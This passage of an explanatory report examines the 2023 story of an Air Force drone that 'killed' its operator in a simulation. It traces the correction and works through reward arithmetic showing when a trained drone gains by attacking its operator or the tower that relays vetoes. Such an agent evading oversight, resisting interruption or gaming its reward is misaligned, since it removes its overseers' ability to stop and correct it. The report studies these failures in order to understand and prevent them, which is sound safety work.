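# AI drones that attack their operators in simulated tests: specification gaming, reward hacking and how far the reports can be verified

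## Background: rewards, simulators and what counts as a simulated test

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because the operator kept forbidding it to strike its targets. The account spread widely online. On 2 June the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, posted a correction saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact quotes the correction in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

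Whether anyone ran such a test is a separate question from whether a drone trained that way might turn on its operator, and answering one does not settle the other. Statements and test records bear on the first question, while the second depends on the theory of how AI systems learn and on experiments with such systems. Hamilton withdrew the claim that the test took place while calling the result "a plausible outcome", according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*.

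### Learning from a score

The drone in the story earned points for destroying missile sites. This language comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program is trained by trial and error and actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The program that chooses the actions is called the agent. At each step it receives some information about its surroundings, such as position, fuel and radar signals, and picks an action, such as turning, climbing or firing. The simulator then works out what happens next and returns a number, the reward, which is calculated by a rule called the reward function. The drone's reward function might give ten points for every missile site destroyed and nothing for anything else.

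One run of the mission, from take-off to a fixed end, is an episode. Then the simulator resets and the drone starts again. The agent's score for an episode of T steps is the sum of its rewards:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Training changes the policy, the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. At the start those probabilities are close to arbitrary, so the drone moves and fires almost at random. Occasionally a missile hits a site and the drone earns ten points. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that the actions leading up to the hit become slightly more probable, and over many episodes these adjustments produce behaviour that looks skilled. This process depends on exploration, which means trying actions that the current policy does not favour. An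 action that the drone never tries cannot earn points, so training cannot reinforce it. Training therefore takes many attempts, most of them bad, which is also why engineers do it in simulators and not with aircraft.

Ten points for a hit may come too rarely for the drone to learn anything, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress, called shaping rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these can make an impossible learning task possible, but they also replace the real objective with a proxy. Suppose the drone also earns 0.1 points for every kilometre it flies toward a site. A drone that covers 150 kilometres of approach and destroys two sites earns 15 + 20 = 35 points. A drone that shuttles back and forth, covering 400 kilometres of approach without firing, earns 40, so training favours the shuttling. Engineers who anticipate this can prevent it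 by subtracting the same amount for each kilometre of retreat, so that any loop sums to zero.

### Gaming the score

The shuttling drone is an invented case of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues gave the term its standard definition in *Specification gaming* (2020). They use "specification" broadly, to cover both the reward function and the simulator in which the agent trains. Reward hacking, as this report uses the term, is a narrower kind of specification gaming, in which a system gets a high score from its reward or grader without doing the intended task.

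An example shows the difference between reward hacking and specification gaming. Suppose a parent pays a child a dollar for every bag of leaves that reaches the kerb. The child carries out a bag, collects the dollar, tips the leaves back onto the lawn after dark and fills the bag again. This is reward hacking, because the child keeps earning dollars while the lawn stays covered. Now suppose the parent asks for a lawn free of leaves, and the child sweeps them all into the neighbour's garden. This is specification gaming, but the child has also done the job, because the lawn is clear, exactly as the parent asked.

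Researchers use these terms more loosely. Dharna and colleagues treat "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too, but a few lines later it lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring rule, including by a system that has finished training.

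There is a formal version as well, which Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. Let J(π) be the average score that a policy π earns over many episodes. Compare the reward the engineers wrote down (the proxy) with the one they would have written had they been able to capture exactly what they wanted (the true reward). The proxy is unhackable if an improvement on it never costs anything on the true reward, so that for any two policies π and π′:

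$$J_{proxy}(\pi') > J_{proxy}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_{true}(\pi') \geq J_{true}(\pi)$$

The shaped reward above fails this test because moving from the striking drone to the shuttling one raises the proxy from 35 to 40 but lowers the number of destroyed sites from two to none. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most practical reward functions as hackable to some degree. Its examples include a drone that earns reward for covering users on the ground and drains its battery dangerously by hovering near them.

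The fault can lie in the reward or in the simulator, though Dharna and colleagues, who draw this distinction, admit that the boundary is fuzzy. If the reward favors the wrong behavior, as with the shuttling drone, engineers rewrite it. If the reward is reasonable but the simulator has a flaw, such as a bug that marks a site as destroyed when the drone only flies through it, they fix the simulator.

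This process requires neither malice nor any understanding of what the designers wanted. The designers' wishes affect training only if they are written into the reward or the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe game-playing agents that piled up points while neglecting the goal of the game, and remark that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Hamilton's statement that the drone "started realizing" its operator was keeping it from scoring points could describe nothing more than a shift in probabilities toward actions that had scored well.

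Reward hacking can also involve understanding what was intended. The child with the leaves knows what the parent meant, and a language model that has read a lot about cheating may be in a similar position. The definition that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use covers both cases because it requires only that the action is unintended and scores highly, whatever the motive.

### The mission, and who has the last word

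Hamilton's drone was flying a mission called suppression of enemy air defences, and its targets were surface-to-air missile sites. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), a doctrine manual, defines suppression as activity to "neutralize, destroy, or degrade" such defences by destructive or disruptive means. Its historical example is the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which Egyptian missile batteries in the Sinai kept the Israeli Air Force from accomplishing its mission until Israeli infantry attacked them.

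Under this doctrine, destroying a site is only one way to suppress it, and jamming its radar may work just as well, so a reward for each site destroyed only approximates the mission's goal. Planners are also supposed to coordinate with intelligence staff before they destroy a radar, because its signals may provide useful information. A human operator therefore has ordinary reasons to refuse a strike on a target that the drone has identified correctly. A reward of ten points per site that did not depend on refusals would not account for any of these reasons.

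In Hamilton's story, a human gives the final go or no-go. This could mean a veto rule, where a strike goes ahead unless the operator forbids it, or an approval rule, where a strike needs the operator's permission. If the drone loses contact with the operator, it fires under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. So whether the drone would gain anything by silencing the operator depends on which rule the simulator enforced. Hamilton's wording fits both, because his operator sometimes "would say yes" and sometimes would tell the drone not to kill.

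Military writers make roughly the same distinction between a "human on the loop" and a "human in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that operators on the loop can monitor a weapon and halt its attack, while a weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. Selecting a target differs slightly from approving one that the machine proposes, but in both cases the machine must wait for a person. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the White House ordered it to review in 2026, recognises both categories.

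The aircraft itself may not show which rule applies. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target. The approval rule therefore comes from operating procedure, since the hardware would also allow a veto rule.

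### Five things people call a simulation

Before the correction came out, The War Zone could not tell what sort of simulated environment Hamilton meant, and said it might have been entirely virtual or partly live. The Air Force then said there had been "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". People use "simulation" and "test" loosely, for at least five activities that differ in what they can reveal about a machine.

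In a thought experiment, people reason through a scenario without running any software. If the drone attacks its operator, that is a prediction, and it is only as good as the argument behind it. In a tabletop exercise, several people play out a scenario in turns, and an umpire decides the consequences of each move. Someone may play the drone and announce a strike on the control station. A person rather than a machine chose that move, though the players may still learn a lot from it about gaps in their plans.

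A scripted computer simulation runs software, but programmers write the drone's behaviour by hand. For example, a rule might tell the drone to fire if a radar is in range and no veto has arrived. Rules can still interact badly and produce behaviour the programmers did not expect. But because the program does not learn, it does not develop a strategy to earn points.

A trained agent is different because nobody writes its behaviour, and its policy emerges from the score. The operator in such a simulation is probably also software, a few lines of code that answer yes or no, because few people would sit through all the episodes that training takes. For the drone to learn to kill this operator, the programmers must first have given the operator a location in the simulated world, let missiles destroy whatever is there, and made the vetoes stop once the operator is gone. Anyone with the source code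 could check each of these choices.

The last activity is a live flight with simulated weapons. On 14 December 2020 the Air Force put an AI system named ARTUMu aboard a U-2 spy plane at Beale Air Force Base in California. Kahn (2020), in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, reported that a human pilot flew the aircraft while the AI had final authority over its radar and other sensors, on a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. An officer could truthfully call such an event a simulated strike, a flight test or an AI experiment, and listeners would picture something different in each case.

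| Activity | What determines the drone's moves | Records it normally leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | The person reasoning | Slides, notes or an essay; sometimes nothing |
| Tabletop exercise | The players and the umpire | Scenario document, list of participants, umpire's notes, written review |
| Scripted computer simulation | Rules that programmers wrote | Source code, scenario files, a log of each run |
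| Simulation with a trained agent | A policy learned from reward | All of these, plus the reward function, training settings, score curves and saved copies of the policy |
| Live flight with simulated weapons | A pilot, a script or a trained policy | Flight authorisation, safety review, recorded flight data, crew reports |

The records from a trained agent can be good enough for other people to repeat the work. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a small study of agents in a simulated grid, came with public code that builds the environment, trains both agents and reproduces every figure and table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends routinely logging real task results separately from the training reward, and that log would be the most revealing record. For a drone like Hamilton's, it would show points rising while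 the share of strikes that the operator had allowed fell.

Records of this kind need not be public, and military ones often are not. The number of records also depends on how far a project has progressed. The Congressional Research Service notes that Pentagon policy requires hardware and software testing for the autonomous weapons it covers, and new testing whenever machine learning changes how a system operates. A formal weapons programme should therefore produce many records, while a researcher trying out an idea on an office computer before any programme exists may leave a single folder of files.

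## What was said in 2023 and what the record contains

Nobody has published any files from the test that Hamilton described. The public record of it begins with four paragraphs near the end of a long conference article, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body for aviation, held the summit at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023, with just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Two editors of the society's magazine wrote the article, which first covers the war in Ukraine, satellites, pilot training and procurement. The passage on Hamilton appears under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

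Hamilton's audience had good reason to take him seriously, because he was one of the people most likely to know if the Air Force had trained a drone to hunt missile sites. He was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, and he commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. That group tests munitions on aircraft such as the F-15 and F-16, from laboratory work to open-air flights, according to IDGA's speaker profile, *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*. He had earlier directed the Air Force's AI research partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and helped develop a system that keeps F-16s from flying into the ground. The War Zone reported that at Eglin he was directly involved in Project VENOM, a plan to fly six F-16s with autonomous software.

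### From the talk to the correction

The story began to spread widely on Thursday 1 June. Twitter user Armand Domalewski shared the society's summary, and the American radio station 98.7 The River picked it up from him in *It Looks Like the Machines Are Already Taking Over* (2023). That evening, Vice published *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which drew tens of thousands of interactions on social media within hours, according to Channel 4. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines.

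Vice's log of changes to its article gives a rough order of events. At 8.37 p.m. on 1 June, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" to make clear that nobody had died. At 12.55 a.m. on 2 June, they added that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. At 7.30 a.m., they added the society's message that Hamilton had misspoken. So the Air Force's denial seems to have come some hours before Hamilton's correction.

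Until that message arrived, the society had treated the talk as an account of a simulation that had been run. Vice reported that the society had described Hamilton's subject as a "simulated test" in which a drone earned points for killing simulated targets, and had stressed only that it was not a live test. The hosts had evidently heard nothing in the talk that marked the story as hypothetical.

Hamilton contacted the society's magazine to correct the record, according to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* (2023). On the Thursday, Defense News asked the 96th Test Wing, his group's parent unit, for an interview with him, but the wing replied that he was unavailable, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

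### Hamilton's words and the society's

Robinson and Bridgewater tell the story partly in their own words and partly in quotations from Hamilton, and reporters often confused the two. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) printed the editors' sentence about the drone's "higher mission" as a quotation from Hamilton. It also reported him as saying he "saw a simulated test". The editors had written only that "one simulated test saw" a drone receive this mission, so the claim that Hamilton watched the test is probably a misreading.

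| Part of the story | Hamilton's quoted words | The editors' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | "We were training it in simulation" | "one simulated test" |
| Task | Identify and target a missile threat | A mission to find and destroy missile sites |
| Operator's part | Sometimes says yes, sometimes tells the drone not to kill | Gives the final go or no-go |
| Reward | "it got its points by killing that threat" | Training had "reinforced" destruction as the preferred option |
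| Attack | The drone killed the operator | The drone attacked the operator in the simulation |
| Reason | The operator was "keeping it from accomplishing its objective" | Refusals were "interfering with its higher mission" |
| Penalty | "You're gonna lose points if you do that" | Absent |
| Tower | The drone starts destroying the communication tower | Absent |

Nearly the whole story is in direct quotations from Hamilton, so loose paraphrase cannot account for it. If the editors transcribed him correctly, he said that people were training a system in simulation and that it killed its operator. The word "test", however, appears only in the summary. It suggests a formal event with a plan and a report, whereas an engineer might train something in simulation as routine work.

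His opening claim, "We were training it in simulation", describes a trained agent if taken literally, since he goes on to mention points and behaviour that changed during training. He never says who "we" are. The word could mean the Air Force, his former colleagues at MIT or a contractor. If the later correction is true, he must have meant "we" as a teacher does when working through an example.

Hamilton's claim about points indicates only the direction of the reward. He gave no amounts, mentioned no penalty for striking a target after a refusal, and left unclear whether the simulator would have allowed such a strike. The War Zone asked how the drone could have fired on the human if it needed a human's permission for every lethal strike, and wondered whether it had been able to rewrite its own parameters, which would have been a remarkable ability. A more ordinary explanation would be that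 the simulator used a veto rule, under which the drone could strike without permission unless a human objected.

The quotations about the killing contain no mention of a weapon, the operator's location or what happened to the refusals afterwards. They do include a motive, which is that the operator was in the way. A log of rewards and actions would not contain a motive, so the motive must be someone's interpretation, whether the events were simulated or imagined.

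The penalty implies that someone noticed the attacks, changed the reward function to deduct points for killing the operator, and trained the drone again or for longer. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points when they could have made the attack impossible, for instance with a geofence, an area marked off in software where the weapon cannot fire. That is a fair question about a real weapon, but it has less force for a research simulation, because researchers may want to find out what a penalty does.

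The published account ends with the drone attacking the communication tower. It gives no outcome for the missile sites and no further fix. The editors warned that their article was only a snapshot of two days of talks, so Hamilton may have told his audience more. He did not give the rules that would determine whether such a drone earned any points for attacking an operator or a tower.

His account also gives no programme name, date, simulator, learning algorithm or number of runs, so it leaves others no way to look for the test. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* complained that nobody had explained what kind of simulation it was, which AI program went wrong or whether the program belonged to the government. The number of runs matters because an untrained drone will occasionally hit its operator by accident, and one such hit among thousands of episodes would mean very little. A drone that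 had learned to attack would do so repeatedly, and more often as training continued. Hamilton's story fits the second pattern, but he did not say how often the drone attacked.

Retellings also removed detail. In the version from 98.7 The River, the drone attacks the operator and "subsequently" destroys the tower, as if in a single flight. That version omits the penalty and so loses the point of the anecdote, which was that a patch to the reward produced a new way around the operator.

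### Explanations that pull apart

The Air Force and Hamilton explained the talk in several phrases that differ in what is denied and who is blamed, though news reports treated them as equivalent.

Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Insider that the Department of the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She added that Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal". The denial rules out a simulation by the Air Force, but the rest of her statement is less conclusive. Nobody has published the words around Hamilton's remark, so readers can't check whether the context changes its meaning. An anecdote is usually a story about something that happened, so "anecdotal" doesn't rule out a real simulation. Stefanek also wrote "It appears", which sounds more like a guess about what Hamilton had meant than a report of what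 he had told her.

Her later statement to The War Zone was firmer: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." If this is true, no software ran at Eglin or anywhere else. The phrase "thought experiment" appears in Hamilton's correction but not in her earlier statement to Insider, as The War Zone quoted it.

According to the society's notice, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", which puts the fault with him, whereas "taken out of context" implies that the people who repeated him were at fault. The Air Force later leaned toward blaming the press. Its spokesperson told the trade publication DefenseScoop that the service had clarified Hamilton's statement "immediately after inaccurate reporting occurred". But if Hamilton misspoke, reporters who quoted him correctly were reporting accurately. Hamilton and the press may both have been partly at fault, since some outlets embellished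 a story that was already wrong.

Hamilton's correction that he misspoke is easier to believe than it looks at first, because he may have left out an introduction. If he had begun with "suppose" or "imagine", the rest of his quoted remarks could have stood unchanged, including "we". A single wrong word or figure, the usual kind of slip, could not explain the remarks, because they run through two rounds of training and include a reason for the killing and an imagined instruction to the drone. The missing introduction remains an assumption about a sentence that nobody has reported.

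The correction's most specific claim is that the thought experiment came "from outside the military". It did not name the source, and Full Fact said it had no further details about the idea's origin. The claim also does not fit well with other accounts. Defense News reporters wrote of a thought experiment "from the service", and a senior Pentagon official, Michael Horowitz, offered it as an example of the Defense Department taking safety seriously. His example is weaker if an outsider devised the scenario and an officer only repeated it.

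The notice raises the same difficulty as the original article because it also mixes quotation with paraphrase. Hamilton is quoted as saying that "we've never run that experiment", that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible, and that the example shows real challenges with AI. The claim that the scenario came from outside the military is in the society's own words, as is the broadest denial, that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

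### What headquarters might not know

When Stefanek's first statement was the only denial available, The War Zone pointed out that the Air Force press office at the Pentagon might not know about a fairly obscure test at Eglin, especially one that took place entirely in a virtual environment. The publication had asked the 96th Test Wing directly and had not heard back. The objection has some weight, since a few people with a simulator could do what Hamilton described in a week, without needing approval from Washington.

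It does not apply to Hamilton, who ran the operations group at Eglin and oversaw AI testing for the whole service. The "real or simulated" denial that the society attributed to him covers the kind of virtual test that The War Zone had in mind. Anyone who still thinks the Air Force ran the simulation has to suppose that he described it accurately in May and then gave a false correction in June. He would have had a motive, because his remarks had embarrassed his service, and how much weight his denial deserves is a separate question. But no document or second witness contradicts it.

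The denials do not rule out a small simulation at a university or a contractor. Stefanek spoke for the Department of the Air Force, and Hamilton's denial, as the society reported it, covered weaponised AI tested "in this way" by the Air Force. Such a simulation would contradict the description of the story as a thought experiment, unless Hamilton had heard about it second-hand and believed it was hypothetical. Full Fact left this possibility open, saying it could not verify what simulations the Air Force "or other organisations it works with" might have run.

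Three fact-checkers examined the claim, but none had a source beyond Hamilton and the Air Force, so their agreement adds little to the denials themselves. Full Fact found no evidence that the incident had occurred as described. Channel 4 saw "strong evidence" that it had not, but noted that it had no access to internal documents. In *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, an article for the American site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2023) rated the claim "False". Tuquero wrote to Stefanek but received no reply. Gizmodo raised the possibility that the government was hiding a real test, but conceded that it had no evidence for this.

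### What the experts thought

Four specialists gave their reactions to the episode in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*. None of them claimed to have seen records of a test, so their remarks are useful as evidence of how experts received the story but don't establish what happened.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. When he heard the story, before the correction came out, he guessed that Hamilton meant a BOGGSAT, military slang for a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table" who work through a what-if scenario. That would explain how the word "simulation" got into the talk. It fits less well with a thought experiment from outside the military, unless the people at the table were outsiders or had borrowed the idea.

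He was also the most dismissive of the four about the scenario: "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described." One of his reasons was the review that Pentagon policy requires for autonomous weapons, which he said "would have caught anything like this". The review is a reason to doubt that the Air Force would field such a drone, but a poor reason to doubt the simulation, because engineers would hope to catch the problem in a simulation. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had the same thought when she first heard the story: "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". She also worried immediately that science-fiction fears would obscure the context.

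Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems and has published books on military AI. His doubts were more technical. He said that agents trained by reinforcement learning do surprising things all the time, but rarely because they have some higher understanding and turn on their controller. More often they take directions literally or find "hacks in their reward system". His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost, so it never lost.

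Scharre's point is a stronger objection to Hamilton's wording than to the behaviour he described. Reinforcement learning does not require any "realising", and without it the same events would look much more like the cases Scharre considers common. Scharre called the scenario "a good thought experiment", on the grounds that systems do sometimes behave in surprising ways.

Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, praised the thought experiment in an email to DefenseScoop as a way of considering safety problems "even before a simulation, let alone a future battlefield". He had recently helped revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and he had the clearest institutional interest of the four in giving a reassuring answer.

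The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* also reported doubts among British specialists. Its reporter had spent several hours talking to experts in defence and AI, all of whom were "very sceptical". One thought the story lacked "important context". The article also reported a suggestion on social media that any such experiment was more likely a planned scenario than a test of a drone powered by machine learning. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, explained that designers deal with this risk by adding a second computer, programmed by older methods, which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. Real aircraft may well have this protection, but a bare training simulation might not, since a simulated crash harms no one.

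Shanahan thought the Air Force should have let Hamilton sit down with 20 defence reporters and explain himself. DefenseScoop asked for an interview with Hamilton and more information about what had happened. The Air Force answered with the brief statement about inaccurate reporting.

### The search for a source

A recording of the talk would show whether Hamilton introduced his story as hypothetical, but none of the news reports from June 2023 cites one. They quote the society's article, and Vice adds that the society's editors also relayed the talk in a podcast. In that podcast, Robinson and Bridgewater discuss their highlights of the summit, so it is a second account by the same two listeners. The exact wording of the most-quoted passage therefore depends on their notes or on a recording they have not released.

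A search for released military records of such a test found none, and two searches for it in AI incident databases also found nothing. This is only weak evidence that no such test took place, since military test records often stay private.

Hamilton still held both of his posts on 8 January 2024, more than seven months after the talk, according to the caption of an official photograph (U.S. Air Force, *Col. Tucker Hamilton*). He also continued to speak publicly about AI. In *At Altitude*, Eddins introduced an interview with him for the Air Force's *Airman Magazine* by regretting that films and social media so often show AI turning violently on its creators. Eddins did not mention in the introduction that Hamilton had told the best-known recent story of this kind.

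The published notes to Wings Museum's *Behind the Wings*, a podcast from his time in the job, make a similar point. They list among its lessons that a "Hollywood Bias" makes AI seem scarier than it is, and that AI is software that has to follow narrow rules set by people. According to the editors, he had warned in London that AI comes up with highly unexpected strategies to reach its goal. The emphasis had changed, but the two messages are compatible, since a program can follow its rules exactly and still surprise the people who wrote them.

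Hamilton has since retired from the Air Force. An episode on Fountain, a podcast platform, introduces him as chief executive of an education organisation called STEM-ed, and Simon & Schuster's *Tucker Hamilton* advertises his book of advice on discipline and resilience. The most promising lead is an interview he gave as a former officer, Davies's *Will AI Replace Fighter Pilots*. It lists a chapter of almost eight minutes called "Thought Exercise Presentation", followed by one on how to make sure that an AI drone does not hit a bus. The first chapter's title resembles the wording of the correction, but the episode notes do not connect it with the London talk, and it may refer to another scenario.

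The outsider who supposedly devised the thought experiment remains unidentified. Vice compared the scenario to the "paperclip maximiser", proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, in which a powerful AI told only to make paperclips removes anyone who gets in its way. It also mentioned a more recent paper, with a co-author affiliated with Google DeepMind, about an AI that eliminates potential threats in pursuit of its goal. Vice did not present either as Hamilton's source, and its descriptions of them do not mention missile sites, an operator's refusals or a communication tower.

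Another possible influence was the work of Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, an American exchange officer with the Royal Air Force, whose talk in London Robinson and Bridgewater describe after Hamilton's. Brown was preparing short stories about future operations for military decision-makers, on subjects including AI, drones and human-machine teaming. Nothing links Hamilton's scenario to Brown's series, which in any case came from inside the military.

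## Theory: when attacking the operator would pay

Even if nobody ran Hamilton's simulation, we can work out which rules would have led the drone to attack its operator. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, so a drone would learn to attack its operator only if attacking scored better than obeying. That depends on a few choices in the simulator's design, which a small invented mission can illustrate.

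### Ten missile sites

Suppose a mission lasts long enough to visit n = 10 missile sites, one per turn, and the drone earns r = 10 points for each site it destroys. The operator vetoes a share v = 0.3 of the shots. The simulator blocks those shots, so the drone wastes those turns. The drone can also spend the time needed for c = 1 site on killing the operator, after which no more vetoes arrive. On average, obeying earns

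$$rn(1 - v) = 10 \times 10 \times 0.7 = 70$$

and killing the operator at the start earns

$$r(n - c) = 10 \times 9 = 90$$

The drone does better by attacking whenever nv is greater than c, meaning that it would lose more sites to vetoes than to the attack. Here it would lose three sites to vetoes and one to the attack. If the operator vetoed fewer than one shot in ten, the drone would do better by obeying.

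An attack that often fails can still raise the drone's expected score. If it works with probability q and a failed attack loses only one turn, it earns 90q + 63(1 − q) points on average, which exceeds the 70 from obeying once q passes 0.26. The attack has to come early, though, because with three turns left obeying earns another 21 points and attacking only 20. A fully trained drone would therefore kill the operator soon after take-off, before it had received a single veto. In Hamilton's account, the drone "started realizing" that the operator sometimes refused, which fits this arithmetic only if it learned this over many training episodes and not during one flight.

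In Hamilton's account, the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator. With a penalty of P points, attacking still pays as long as

$$P < r(nv - c) = 10 \times (3 - 1) = 20$$

A penalty of 15 leaves the attack worth 75, so the drone would still kill its operator. A penalty of 50 reduces the attack's value to 40, well below that of obedience. But if the vetoes reach the drone through a communication tower, and destroying the tower also takes one turn and carries no penalty, then attacking the tower earns 90. Penalizing that attack would shift the problem to the next way of blocking the vetoes. In *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator*, Tom's Hardware guessed that the drone might jam the signal next. The second half of Hamilton's story, which makes the drone sound cunning, follows from the same arithmetic as the first.

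### Changing the rules

Under an approval rule, attacking the operator does not raise the drone's score at any point in the mission. The drone needs the operator's approval before each shot, so if it kills the operator at take-off, it scores nothing. If it waits until the last turn, it averages 63, because it uses that turn on the operator instead of a tenth site.

Rewarding the drone only for targets that the operator would have approved also removes the incentive. After killing the operator, the drone can destroy nine sites, but on average 30% of them are worth nothing, so it earns 63 points, compared with 70 for obeying. If instead a site earns nothing only when the drone strikes it against a veto, the attack is worth 90 again, because a dead operator issues no vetoes. The simulator can calculate what the operator would have decided when the operator is a few lines of code, but nobody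 can do that for a real person who has been killed.

Points for destroyed sites only approximate the mission's real goal, which is safe passage for aircraft. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write that reward functions often have this fault, mixing what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

The attack also has to be possible in the simulation, so the operator must have a location there. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a real example of a system that can't act against its operators. MuZero has no information about the people who could switch it off and no way to stop them, so they can do so whatever its goals are.

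Hamilton's account also leaves open what a veto did. If the simulator let the drone fire despite a veto, the drone could earn the full 100 points by ignoring the operator and would gain nothing by killing them. If each forbidden strike instead lost the drone d points, ignoring the vetoes would earn 100 − 3d, which falls below 90 once d is more than about 3.3. The story therefore makes sense only if a veto blocked the shot or carried a large enough penalty.

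| Rules of the simulation | Obey | Kill the operator first | Destroy the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, no penalties | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Veto rule, 50 points off for killing the operator | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Veto rule, 50 points off for either attack | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Approval rule | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Points only for targets the operator would have approved | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Missiles cannot hit the operator or the tower | 70 | Impossible | Impossible |

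### Firing without permission

The War Zone's question about permission is the main objection to the story. Tom's Hardware phrased it as "Did the operator okay the attack that targeted him?"

One reply is that under a veto rule, the shot goes ahead unless the operator stops it. A human might not notice in time where the missile was heading. A scripted operator might not veto the shot, because its programmers wrote rules for judging missile sites but not for a shot at the operator itself.

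The other reply is that the permission check covered only some targets. Programmers who want the operator to approve strikes on missile sites might put the check only in the code that handles those sites, without thinking about shots at anything else. This explains how the drone could fire at the operator, but not what it would gain. If strikes on missile sites still need approval, the drone ends up with no points, because the operator can no longer approve them. For the attack to raise the drone's score, the simulator has to allow strikes on missile sites when the operator doesn't answer. It could have this default even if the operator normally answered every request.

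The drone also has to discover the attack. Early in training, when it hits perhaps one site in ten, obeying earns 7 points and attacking earns 9, so the advantage is 2 points instead of 20. Random variation in scores can easily obscure a difference that small. Even with a skilled drone, in about 15% of missions the operator vetoes at most one shot, and obeying then earns 90 points or more. The drone would have to try the attack by chance many times before training reliably favoured it.

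Hamilton's story therefore needs all of the following:

1. The drone earns points for destroying sites, whether or not the operator would have wanted them destroyed.
2. Vetoes block shots or cost points, and they come often enough to outweigh the time an attack takes.
3. The operator and the tower have positions in the simulated world, and missiles can destroy them.
4. The drone can fire at them without anyone's permission.
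5. Once the operator or the link is gone, the drone can go on striking missile sites and earning points.
6. Any penalty for the attack is smaller than the gain.
7. The drone tries the attack often enough in training, and the learning algorithm registers the benefit.

A hastily written simulator could meet most of these conditions by accident. The third is the least likely to be met that way, because a drone can learn to hunt missile sites without an operator on the map. Engineers who placed one within the drone's range would probably want to see how the drone responded. A real simulation with this result therefore seems more likely to be a deliberate safety experiment than routine training that went wrong.

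### Learning algorithms that overlook a veto

The seventh condition depends on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with some common algorithms would not attack the operator even when doing so would earn more reward. Researchers have studied this since 2016, when a paper on interrupting AI agents made headlines as Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the headlines missed the point, because installing a kill switch is easy and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

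The headlines were based on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it back in. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it keeps learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

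Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which predicts the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate toward a target made up of the reward r it has just received and a prediction for the next situation s′:

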